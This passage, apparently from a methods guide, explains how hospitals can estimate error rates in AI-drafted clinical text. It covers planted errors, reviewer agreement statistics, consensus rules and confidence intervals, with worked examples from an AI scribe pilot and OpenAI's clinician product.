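Bitterman, who worked on another study of AI-drafted messages, warns in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* that clinicians could miss harmful errors as they rely more on language models. A hospital should therefore measure separately how many errors the model makes and how many remain after clinicians edit its drafts. Reviewers can count the first in a dedicated grading session, but to count the second they have to compare the unedited drafts with the final documents, as Yesil recommends.

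### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A team can measure reviewer sensitivity by planting known errors in some of the outputs. Suppose it changes 20 statements without telling the reviewers which ones, and they find 12. Their sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If they also report 30 errors that the model made itself, the estimated total is:

30 ÷ 0.60 = 50

Reviewers would then have missed about 20 of the model's own errors. The 30 must exclude the planted errors, and someone should check that all 30 are real, because dividing by the sensitivity would scale up any false alarms along with the true errors.

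The estimate is rough when the team plants only a few errors. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 39% to 78%, so the total could be from 38 to 78 errors. If they had found 60 of 100, the range would be about 43 to 60.

Planting more errors does not help if they are the wrong kind. The emergency department trial had 44 errors of the two types described above, and clinicians corrected 24. Suppose a team knew only about those 24 and had measured sensitivity by planting only unsupported statements, of which clinicians caught 82%. It would have estimated a total of 29 errors. If it had planted only wrong abbreviations, of which they caught 27%, it would have estimated 88. Neither estimate is close to 44, so the team has to plant several types of error and calculate sensitivity separately for each. To measure how well reviewers find omissions,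 it can delete an allergy or a current drug from an otherwise correct summary.

Reviewers may disagree with the designers about which errors are serious, as the RadMatch study found. A clinician outside the review should therefore grade the severity of the planted errors first, so that the team can calculate sensitivity for significant errors alone.

Even with the right types and severities, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A model can carry one mistake through a whole summary, so every part agrees with it. Someone who plants an error by changing a single sentence may leave a contradiction elsewhere that reveals the error. Reviewers who know that the outputs contain planted errors may also search harder than usual. In both cases, the measured sensitivity would be too high and the estimated total too low. Very subtle planted errors would have the opposite effect.

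Reusing real errors from a pilot makes the test more realistic because the model wrote them. But the team can only reuse errors that someone has already found, and these are probably easier to spot than average. Two reviewers who check the same outputs independently can provide a second estimate of how many errors were missed, based on how many they both find.

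## Handling disagreement between reviewers

Two clinicians who check the same answers will often flag different ones, so the team needs a consensus rule for how many reviewers must flag an answer before it counts as an error.

Suppose two reviewers independently read 1,000 answers. Each flags 50 as containing a clinically significant error, but only 25 answers are on both lists. If one flag is enough, 75 answers count as errors and the rate is 7.5%. If both reviewers must flag an answer, the rate is 2.5%, so the choice of rule alone changes the rate by a factor of three.

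Medical researchers faced this problem when they measured harm in hospitals. Thomas and colleagues (2002) had each of 500 medical records reviewed independently three times. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.40 to 0.41 on whether the patient had suffered an adverse event, and 0.19 to 0.23 on whether negligence had caused one. The measured rates varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. Thomas and colleagues concluded that published rates, including those in an influential 2000 report by the US Institute of Medicine, depend heavily on these choices.

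A third reviewer allows a majority vote, but the vote can still give the wrong rate. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 answers contain an error, and that each of three reviewers finds 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. If their mistakes are independent, the results would on average be:

| Flags required | Real errors counted | False alarms counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
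| At least one | 29 | 263 | 29.2% |
| At least two | 24 | 27 | 5.1% |
| All three | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |

The true rate is 3%, so the majority vote overstates it by about 70%. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones by more than 30 to 1, so even a small chance that two reviewers wrongly flag the same correct answer raises the measured rate substantially. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found a similar effect when they simulated reviews of preventable hospital deaths. A majority of three reviewers could overestimate the rate by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as the verdict of 50 reviewers per case.

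### Measuring agreement when errors are rare

The two reviewers in the first example gave the same verdict on 950 of 1,000 answers, so their raw agreement is 95%, mostly because neither flagged 925 of them. Cohen's kappa and a newer measure, Gwet's AC1, correct for chance with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they define chance agreement. For kappa, it is the agreement two reviewers would reach if each placed 50 flags at random:

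chance agreement = (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.905

kappa = (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that this overstates chance when one verdict is rare. In Gwet's account, agreement is due to chance only if at least one reviewer is guessing, and a guess is equally likely to go either way. Frequent guessing would split the verdicts fairly evenly, so a lopsided split suggests that reviewers rarely guess. If both reviewers flag 5% of answers, this gives:

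chance agreement = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.95 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.94

A simpler measure, agreement on errors, leaves out the answers that neither reviewer flagged. It is twice the number of answers both reviewers flagged, divided by the total number of flags, or (2 × 25) ÷ (50 + 50) = 50%. So when one of these reviewers flags an answer, there is a 50% chance that the other has flagged it too.

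The next table compares this pair with two others. One pair reviews a set in which half the answers are wrong. The other flags answers at random and would share 2.5 flags on average.

| | Rare errors: 50 flags each, 25 shared | Common errors: 500 flags each, 475 shared | Random flags: 50 each, 2.5 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0 |
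| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on errors | 50% | 95% | 5% |

AC1 is the same for the pair of reviewers who agree on nearly every error and the pair who flag answers at random. Its weakness is the assumption that a reviewer who guesses is equally likely to flag an answer or not. A tired reviewer who stops reading carefully will probably leave most answers unflagged, and two such reviewers will agree on nearly everything.

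Gwet's own example shows the same problem. Two raters sort 125 people into two categories. One puts two people in the rare category, and the other puts five different people there. Measures like kappa fall slightly below zero, while AC1 would be 0.94. Gwet considers the low values a paradox because the raters agree on 94.4% of people. But if the rare category were "contains an error", the reviewers would not have agreed on a single error, and a value near zero would be more useful as a warning.

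Kappa has a different drawback. It depends on how common errors are. If two reviewers each correctly judge 95% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones, Gwet's formulas give a kappa of 0.81 when half the answers are wrong but only 0.33 when 3% are. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, so a low kappa does not prove that they are careless. It is still informative, because when only 3% of answers are wrong, more than 60% of each reviewer's flags would be false alarms.

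No single number covers all this, so a team should publish four counts: the answers flagged by both reviewers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Readers can then calculate any measure they want. Different measures can give very different results on the same data. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated grader with clinicians on data where about 4% of items were errors, and reported an AC1 of 0.97, a kappa of 0.66 and 67% agreement on errors.

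### Majority votes in a chest X-ray study

A majority vote works best when reviewers are about equally accurate and make independent mistakes. It also assumes that two reviewers who found no error are more likely to be right than one who did, which is doubtful when errors are easy to miss.

In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists' original reports on 600 chest X-rays with reports by an AI model called MAIRA-X. Three radiologists from a panel of nine reviewed each report without knowing its source. The panel flagged 671 faulty sentences or omissions, of which 553 (82%) were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. This figure understates the disagreement, because the researchers counted two radiologists as agreeing if they changed the same sentence, even if their changes differed.

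The published figures give these numbers of errors per 100 reports:

| What counts | Original reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one of three radiologists | 50 | 62 |
| Average number flagged by a single radiologist | 22 | 29 |
| Flagged by at least two of three | 7 | 12 |

Sharma and colleagues expected a majority vote to leave the comparison between the AI and the radiologists roughly unchanged. Requiring two flags instead of one shrinks the absolute gap from 11 errors per 100 reports to 5, but it widens the relative gap, from 22% more errors in the AI reports than in the originals to 68% more. The consensus rule can therefore affect a comparison between two systems as well as the rate for each.

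When only one of three reviewers flags an error, a majority vote dismisses the flag whether or not that reviewer is right. In one case, a radiologist's original report described a collapsed lung that was improving. One reviewer thought the outline of the heart suggested a possible tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and can quickly kill the patient, and marked its omission as a critical error. The other two reviewers changed nothing.

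The three most senior radiologists later re-examined every report that at least one reviewer had marked as having a critical error. By their majority verdict, the share of reports with a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1% for the AI's reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original reports. Because they did not re-examine the other reports, this step could remove false alarms but not find critical errors that all three initial reviewers had missed.

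### Discussion and senior adjudication

Discussion lets a reviewer point to a passage that a colleague overlooked, but it relies on better evidence, rather than confidence or seniority, settling the argument. It can also make a pair look more reliable than it is. Thirteen American physicians, working in pairs, judged whether medical care had caused dangerous laboratory results in hospital patients. After partners discussed their differences, reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between pairs. The partners had mostly learned to agree with each other, and a different pair would still have reached different verdicts.

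A team that resolves disagreements by discussion should record each reviewer's verdict beforehand and calculate agreement from those verdicts. Having a second pair of reviewers assess some of the same answers would show whether the result depends on who the reviewers are.

Senior adjudication relies on the senior clinician being right, and on the reviewers being right whenever they agree. In the example of 1,000 answers, the adjudicator would read only the 50 that were flagged by just one reviewer. Each flag the adjudicator upholds adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate, so the rate could range from about 2.5% with a lenient adjudicator to about 7.5% with a strict one. The adjudicator would not see the 925 answers that neither reviewer flagged, much as the Munich haematologist ruled only on myeloma questions without an agreed answer. Having a second adjudicator read some of the disputed answers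 would show how much the rate depends on one person. Mixing in some undisputed answers, without identifying them, would test whether the reviewers are right when they agree.

The best rule also depends on what the reviewers disagree about. If they disagree about whether a summary gives the wrong dose, one reviewer who can cite the prescription should outweigh two who missed the discrepancy. If they agree on the mistake but not on whether it is clinically significant, the record may not settle the matter, and a majority or average of several independent ratings makes more sense. A sensible protocol would collect every reviewer's flags, check each one against the record, and then have several clinicians rate the severity of the confirmed errors.

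### Weighting reviewers by their estimated accuracy

Some reviewers are more accurate than others, and a statistical model can take this into account. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records that estimates each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. For a review of model outputs, it could work like this:

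1. Start with provisional verdicts, such as the majority vote on each answer.
2. Use these to estimate how common errors are, how many errors each reviewer finds and how many false alarms each raises.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong, giving more weight to the more accurate reviewers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose the model estimates that 3% of answers are wrong. Reviewer A finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, while reviewer B finds 60% and wrongly flags 5%. If only A flags an answer, the calculation is:

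answer is wrong: 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.0096

answer is correct: 0.97 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0092

probability of an error: 0.0096 ÷ (0.0096 + 0.0092) = 51%

If only reviewer B flags an answer, the probability that it contains an error is 7%. If both reviewers flag it, the probability is 97%. Adding up these probabilities across all the answers gives the expected number of errors, without requiring a yes-or-no decision on each disputed answer.

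Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, provide software for this model and several variants. They note that the original method often produces estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are implausible for human reviewers. Their version avoids this by starting from a weak assumption, equivalent to about eight ratings, that each reviewer is right 60% of the time. This assumption has little effect on estimates based on hundreds of errors, but could matter in a review with only 20 or 30 errors.

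The multiplication in the example is valid only if reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true verdict. But some errors are harder for everyone to spot, and reviewers who trained together may miss the same kinds of error. If two of three reviewers never look for omissions, the model may rate those two as accurate and count the third reviewer's correct flags as false alarms.

Two reviewers are also too few for the basic model. The pair who each flagged 50 of 1,000 answers could each have found half of 100 real errors, with no false alarms. They could also have caught every one of about 24 real errors, with the rest of their flags being false alarms. From the counts alone, the rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 10%. The team needs at least a third reviewer or some answers with known errors.

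### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

If a team first checks all the flags and removes the false alarms, it can use the overlap between two reviewers to estimate how many errors neither found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, from how many marked animals they catch again.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 real errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests that B finds about half of all errors. If B's 15 are half of the total, the total is 30:

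(20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so they probably both missed about five.

This assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. Usually, though, some errors are easy for everyone to find. Both reviewers may notice an omitted penicillin allergy but miss a wrong date in an old letter. The easy errors increase the overlap and make the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

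The same counts could come from 50 errors. Suppose eight are so obvious that both reviewers find them. Of the other 42, A finds 12 and B finds 7, with about two shared by chance. A would again have found 20 errors and B 15, with 10 shared. But together they would have missed 25 errors instead of five. The overlap estimate is therefore best treated as a probable minimum. A team can improve it by estimating easy and hard kinds of error separately, if there are enough of each.

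Other problems make the estimated total too high. If A concentrates on medicines and B on dates, they will find few of the same errors even if each is thorough. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because a second reviewer will rarely repeat them. In the chest X-ray study, for instance, we cannot tell from the small overlap alone whether the radiologists missed many errors or many of their flags were unjustified.

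### Reviewer mistakes or clinical uncertainty

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake, which another look at the record may settle, or because the case has no clear answer.

Research on preventable deaths shows how much unreliable judgements can distort a rate. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had physicians review 111 deaths in seven US veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But they often disagreed about which deaths these were.

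*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 383 reviews of American deaths and 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. Only 23% of the variation in the American scores and 27% in the British ones came from differences between cases. The rest came from differences in reviewers' strictness and from inconsistency between individual reviews. When the researchers removed this noise statistically, fewer than 1% of deaths remained probably or definitely preventable.

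Averaging several independent reviews makes a verdict on one case more reliable. If a single review has a reliability of r, the average of k reviews has a reliability of:

(k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability (r) of 0.25, averaging two reviews raises it to 0.40, and reaching 0.80 takes 12. Few teams could afford to have 12 clinicians review each answer. Estimating the overall error rate takes fewer reviews per answer because the estimate also averages over many answers, but the team still has to correct for noise in the reviews.

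The figure of under 1% describes the opinion of an average reviewer, which could be wrong. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against using such judgements to count avoidable deaths, since no one can check what would have happened with better care. Many errors in a model's summary are easier to check because the correct fact is in the record. When only one reviewer flags an error of this kind, averaging the reviewers' judgements could discard a real error.

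Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement in a much larger dataset. HealthBench is OpenAI's general test of health conversations. Its data include 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. If they had marked at random with the same overall pass rate, they would have disagreed in about 35% of cases.

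Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to individual cases. This remainder includes responses that physicians agreed were better or worse, so it should not be read as the share of disagreement due to clinical uncertainty. Based on the published disagreement rate, only about 60% of all the variation in marks came from physicians disagreeing over the same case. Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed disagreement itself, and found that the choice of criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

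Physicians had separately labelled the questions in a subset of 8,526 cases by type of uncertainty, which allowed a more direct test. Disagreement was 28.0% when the question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. This is evidence against real medical uncertainty being the main cause of disagreement. However, the labels describe the question, not the response, and physicians may easily agree that a response to an uncertain question should admit the uncertainty. The labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

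No physician marked the same case twice, so the data don't show whether a disagreement came from a passing lapse or a lasting difference of opinion. Lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal-looking cells) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, but the evidence points more towards missing information and inconsistent judgement than towards firm differences of opinion between well-informed experts. When only one reviewer flags an error, a team can show the flag and the relevant passage from the record to the other reviewer. If that reviewer accepts the flag, they had probably missed the error. If the two still disagree after reading the same passage, they are more likely to have a real difference in judgement. The team can also include a few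 flags it knows to be false, to check whether reviewers accept whatever they are shown.

In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose the reviewers confirm 20 of the 50 lone flags, withdraw 20 and still disagree about 10. The team could report a range from 4.5%, if none of the disputed answers count as errors, to 5.5%, if all of them do. This is much narrower than 2.5% to 7.5%.

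## Calculating the error rate and its uncertainty

The error rate is the number of outputs that reviewers found to contain a clinically significant error, divided by the number they reviewed. It takes more work to estimate how far that rate could be from the one the team would have found by reviewing every output. The pilot of an AI scribe, software that drafts consultation notes, is a good worked example because its published results include the counts but no confidence interval.

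### The UC Davis scribe pilot

Taylor, Jost and colleagues describe the pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at University of California, Davis Health volunteered to use the scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. The team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own clinics. Most rated fewer, so the total was 356 instead of 620.

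The physicians recorded whether each draft had any of four kinds of problem. They graded each problem from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for potentially serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it.

| Problem | Notes affected | Graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 | 5 |
| Possible bias against a vulnerable group | 4 | 2 |

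The 23 serious grades came from 19 notes, because some notes had more than one serious problem. The other 337 notes had no errors that Taylor and colleagues call significant. The error rate was therefore 19 out of 356 notes, or 5.3%.

This cut-off is stricter than the usual definition of a clinically significant error. Problems graded 3 included a note that wrongly said the patient was on methadone and an instruction to increase a dose, contrary to the treatment plan. Either could change a patient's care. The physicians gave 36 grades of 3, and counting them would raise the number of affected notes to between 23 and 55, or 6.5% to 15.4%. The range is wide because the published counts do not show how many of these problems occurred in the same notes.

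### From a count to an interval

The textbook interval, often called the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the scribe, it is 3.0% to 7.7%. The interval works poorly when errors are rare. With one error in 100 outputs, it runs from about −1% to 3%. With no errors, it shrinks to the single value 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails.

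The Wilson interval avoids both problems. If reviewers find x errors in n outputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

centre = (x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4) ÷ (n + z²)

For the scribe pilot:

centre = (19 + 1.92) ÷ (356 + 3.84) = 5.81%

half-width = 1.96 × √(17.99 + 0.96) ÷ 359.84 = 2.37%

The Wilson interval runs from 3.4% to 8.2%. Its centre is slightly above the observed 5.3% because the formula in effect adds about four imaginary notes, half of them with errors. The shift is small in a sample of 356 but would be large in a sample of 20. For one error in 100 outputs, the interval is 0.2% to 5.4%.

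Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several methods on simulated data with a known true rate. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. When a system was right 95% of the time and the sample had 20 cases, the Wald interval contained it in only 66% of samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the figure was 92.5% with 100 cases. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

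The main alternative is the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the true error rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing 19 or fewer errors, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of 19 or more would be 2.5%. For the scribe, the interval is 3.2% to 8.2%. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than Wilson intervals, but they guarantee at least 95% coverage if the outputs are independent. The Wilson interval's coverage sometimes falls below that, to 89% in the worst case Anglin simulated. Wilson is usually good enough for routine reporting, but Clopper-Pearson is better when a team has few errors and wants to claim that a rate is below some limit, because understating the uncertainty could then put patients at risk.

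### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers check 300 outputs and the true rate of clinically significant errors is 1%, the chance that they find none is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore just about compatible with a rate of 1%, and a much higher rate is unlikely.

By the rule of three, if n outputs contain no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, and credited the formula to Hanley. It works for samples of more than about 30. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on one side. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit for 300 error-free outputs from 1% to 1.2%.

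The rule is useful for small subgroups. In the scribe pilot, all 26 notes from ear, nose and throat clinics got a perfect quality score. But 26 error-free notes are compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 11%. If these clinics had the pilot's overall rate of 5.3%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 26 notes would still have been 24%.

Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free outputs. If reviewers find one error in 3,000 outputs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 0.16%, and the team would need a total of about 4,700 outputs with no further errors to bring it back to 0.1%. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% threshold, would have only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 outputs without an error.

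The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, finding none in 300 outputs is compatible with a true rate of 2%.

### How many outputs to review

A team can choose its sample size by deciding how precise the rate has to be. For an expected rate p and a margin of d on either side, the approximate number of independent outputs is:

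n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a rate of 3%, give or take one percentage point:

n = 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,120

Halving the margin of error from one percentage point to half a point quadruples the number of outputs needed, to about 4,470. The calculation also depends on a guess about the error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the team needs about 1,820 outputs for a one-point margin, so it is safer to plan for the highest plausible rate.

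The formula applies separately to each rate the team wants to report. A hospital that wants a margin of one percentage point for each of five departments needs about 1,120 outputs from each department. If it split a total of 1,120 outputs evenly among the five, each department's margin would be about 2.2 points.

### Several answers about the same patient

All of these calculations assume that outputs are independent, but errors tend to cluster within a patient's record. The within-patient correlation measures this clustering as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between patients. At 0, outputs about the same patient are no more alike than outputs about different patients. At 1, the outputs about each patient are either all right or all wrong.

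The design effect converts the correlation into a loss of information. If each patient has m answers:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

For 1,000 answers from 100 patients, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The sample is therefore about as informative as 1,000 / 1.9 = 526 independent answers. If 30 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, correcting for this would widen the Wilson interval from 2.1%–4.3% to 1.8%–4.8%.

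Spreading the same number of answers over more patients reduces the loss. This table keeps the correlation at 0.1.

| Patients | Answers per patient | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.1 | 909 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 | 169 |

Reviewers may prefer many questions per patient, since they have to learn each record only once. With ten answers per patient, though, the sample would have to grow from 1,120 to about 2,130.

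Ignoring the correlation can make an interval badly misleading. In Anglin's simulations, 5 to 50 people each contributed about 30 texts, with a correlation of about 0.11, and uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few patients, which multiplies the equivalent number of answers by about 0.98 for 100 patients but 0.75 for ten. An uncorrected interval worked well when the texts came from a simple random sample of the whole simulated population. A hospital that draws summaries at random from thousands of patients therefore needs less correction than one that picks 100 patients and asks ten questions about each.

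The correlation is hard to guess in advance. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* reports correlations for 39 patient characteristics to help researchers plan trials, but none for model errors. A small pilot on the team's own records is a better guide.

Answers can also cluster by reviewer. The 356 scribe notes came from at most 30 physicians, since one of the 31 rated none, and each physician graded drafts of their own consultations. Errors would cluster if some physicians graded more strictly or if the software transcribed some physicians' speech less accurately. The pilot paper does not report the correlation in errors between notes from the same physician. If it were 0.1, the notes would carry as much information as about 170 independent notes, and the interval would widen from 3.4%–8.2% to 2.8%–9.8%.

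### Resampling by patient

A team can also estimate the interval by resampling its own data, a method called the bootstrap. For 100 patients with ten answers each, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 patients at random from the sample, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten answers for every patient drawn, and calculate the error rate.
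3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Resampling whole patients keeps each patient's answers together, so the interval reflects how errors cluster. Suppose reviewers found 30 errors in the 1,000 answers. If 30 patients had one error each, the interval is 2.1% to 3.9%. If five patients had six each, it is 0.6% to 6.0%. Resampling individual answers would give the same interval in both cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

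Resampling is convenient for reweighted rates from an enriched sample because the team can draw patients within each risk group and reapply the weights each time. It fails when the sample contains no errors, because every resample also has none and the interval is 0% to 0%. Anglin suggests adding an imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer. When people contribute many texts, Anglin also recommends redrawing the texts within each person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, this raised coverage from 91.7% to 94.7%.

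Testing two models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Suppose model A makes errors in 30 of 1,000 independent cases and model B in 20, including 15 cases where both are wrong. The difference in error rates is one percentage point. If the team treats the results as two separate samples, the margin of error is 1.4 points, so the models could be equally good. If the team compares the results case by case, only the 20 cases where exactly one model was wrong affect the comparison. The margin of error falls to 0.9 points, so model B is probably better.

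### Running the model more than once

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same record and prompt can produce different answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models calls consistency under identical conditions "repeatability" and consistency under different conditions "reproducibility".

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in repeatability. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* ran a GPT model and a Gemini model ten times on each of 2,258 cases. The GPT model gave inconsistent answers in 23.6% of cases and the Gemini model in 1.5%, yet their accuracy scores were almost the same when the researchers used each model's most common answer to each case. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did not make the GPT model consistent.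 In a subset of 400 cases with five runs each, it gave inconsistent answers in 16.5% of cases at a temperature of 0.1 and 15.5% at zero.

Newer models also vary between runs. *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* asked three recent models five times how much of each photograph showed burned skin. The typical gap between a model's highest and lowest answers was 5 percentage points for Fable 5, 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

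A model's overall performance can stay similar from run to run while its individual answers change. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* found similar overall performance in three runs, but any two runs disagreed on 3% to 5% of 408 classifications. This disagreement is as large as many of the error rates that clinician reviewers try to measure.

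Rerunning a model on the same cases makes its error rate more precise only if its errors vary between runs. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 3%. Model C always fails on the same 3% of cases. Model D has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs on any of a certain 30% of cases, and never fails on the rest. One run on 1,000 cases gives a margin of about 1.1 points for both. Ten runs on the same cases leave model C's margin unchanged, because every run repeats the same errors, but reduce model D's to about 0.4 points. The design effect also accounts for this if the ten runs of a case are treated like a patient's ten answers.

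If clinicians have to grade every output, their time is better spent on new cases than on reruns. Ten thousand different cases would reduce the margin to about 0.3 points for either model. A small subset is still worth rerunning to find out which kind of model the hospital has, since a second run would often expose model D's errors but never model C's.

Reruns also don't measure how the error rate would vary with new patients. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the fixed set is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the questions. A hospital needs the wider interval because its next patients will not be in the test.

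Many studies give too little information to tell what their intervals cover. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 56 stated how many times the researchers had queried the model. Of the 51 that repeated queries, 28 analysed whether the answers agreed.

### OpenAI's 99.6%

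A larger sample does not reduce bias, which is error that pushes the result in the same direction each time. This matters for OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT for Clinicians, in which 99.6% of responses across 6,924 conversations were rated safe and accurate. The raters were physician advisors, according to the April 2026 launch announcement quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

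If there was one response per conversation, about 28 failed, and the Wilson interval for the share rated safe and accurate is 99.4% to 99.7%. Clustering by physician would not widen it much. If 260 physicians had each rated about 27 conversations, with a within-physician correlation of 0.1, the interval would be 99.2% to 99.8%. Chance is therefore a minor concern. The figure's meaning depends on which cases the physicians tested, what they counted as safe and accurate, how independent they were, and how many errors they missed.

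OpenAI has described the cases only in general terms, as clinical care, documentation and research from the advisors' daily work. The quoted statement does not include how the advisors chose them or how many involved high-risk decisions. The product also does not connect to electronic health records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, so the result is weak evidence about how well the model would search a long chart.

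If emergencies are rare among the cases reviewed, the overall error rate could hide a serious weakness in handling them. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes an independent test in which ChatGPT Health, a separate OpenAI product for consumers, recommended too little urgency in 52% of true emergencies. That result does not apply to the clinicians' product. But if one conversation in 200 involved an emergency, a product could mishandle half of the emergencies and still be safe in more than 99.7% of conversations.

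Neither news report defines "safe and accurate". If a wrong date in a reference counted as a failure, the rate of clinically significant errors would be below 0.4%. If the physicians ignored what a response left out, the rate could be well above that. The unit is also unclear, because the statement gives the number of conversations but the percentage of responses. With three responses per conversation, a 0.4% failure rate could affect up to 1.2% of conversations.

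OpenAI has said that the raters were its own advisors. They rated answers in the course of their work, which exposed them to anchoring, and OpenAI did not mention a second reviewer in the reported statement. The company has also used a more independent design. It reported in June 2026 that a separate panel of physicians had compared answers by its models with answers by other physicians, across 3,500 responses.

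The reports give no estimate of reviewer sensitivity either. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, sensitivity estimates for individual reviewers ranged from 6% to 93%. If OpenAI's advisors caught a third of the faulty responses, the true failure rate would be about 1.2%, twice the upper limit of the Wilson interval.

A much smaller review could test for this kind of bias. OpenAI could draw 300 of the conversations at random and have outside physicians check them against written criteria, without seeing the original ratings. If they confirmed errors in nine, the rate would be 3%, with an interval of 1.6% to 5.6%, and the published 0.4% would clearly be too low by those criteria. If they found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A review of this size could therefore detect a large bias but not confirm the published rate.

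## Extending clinician review with automated graders

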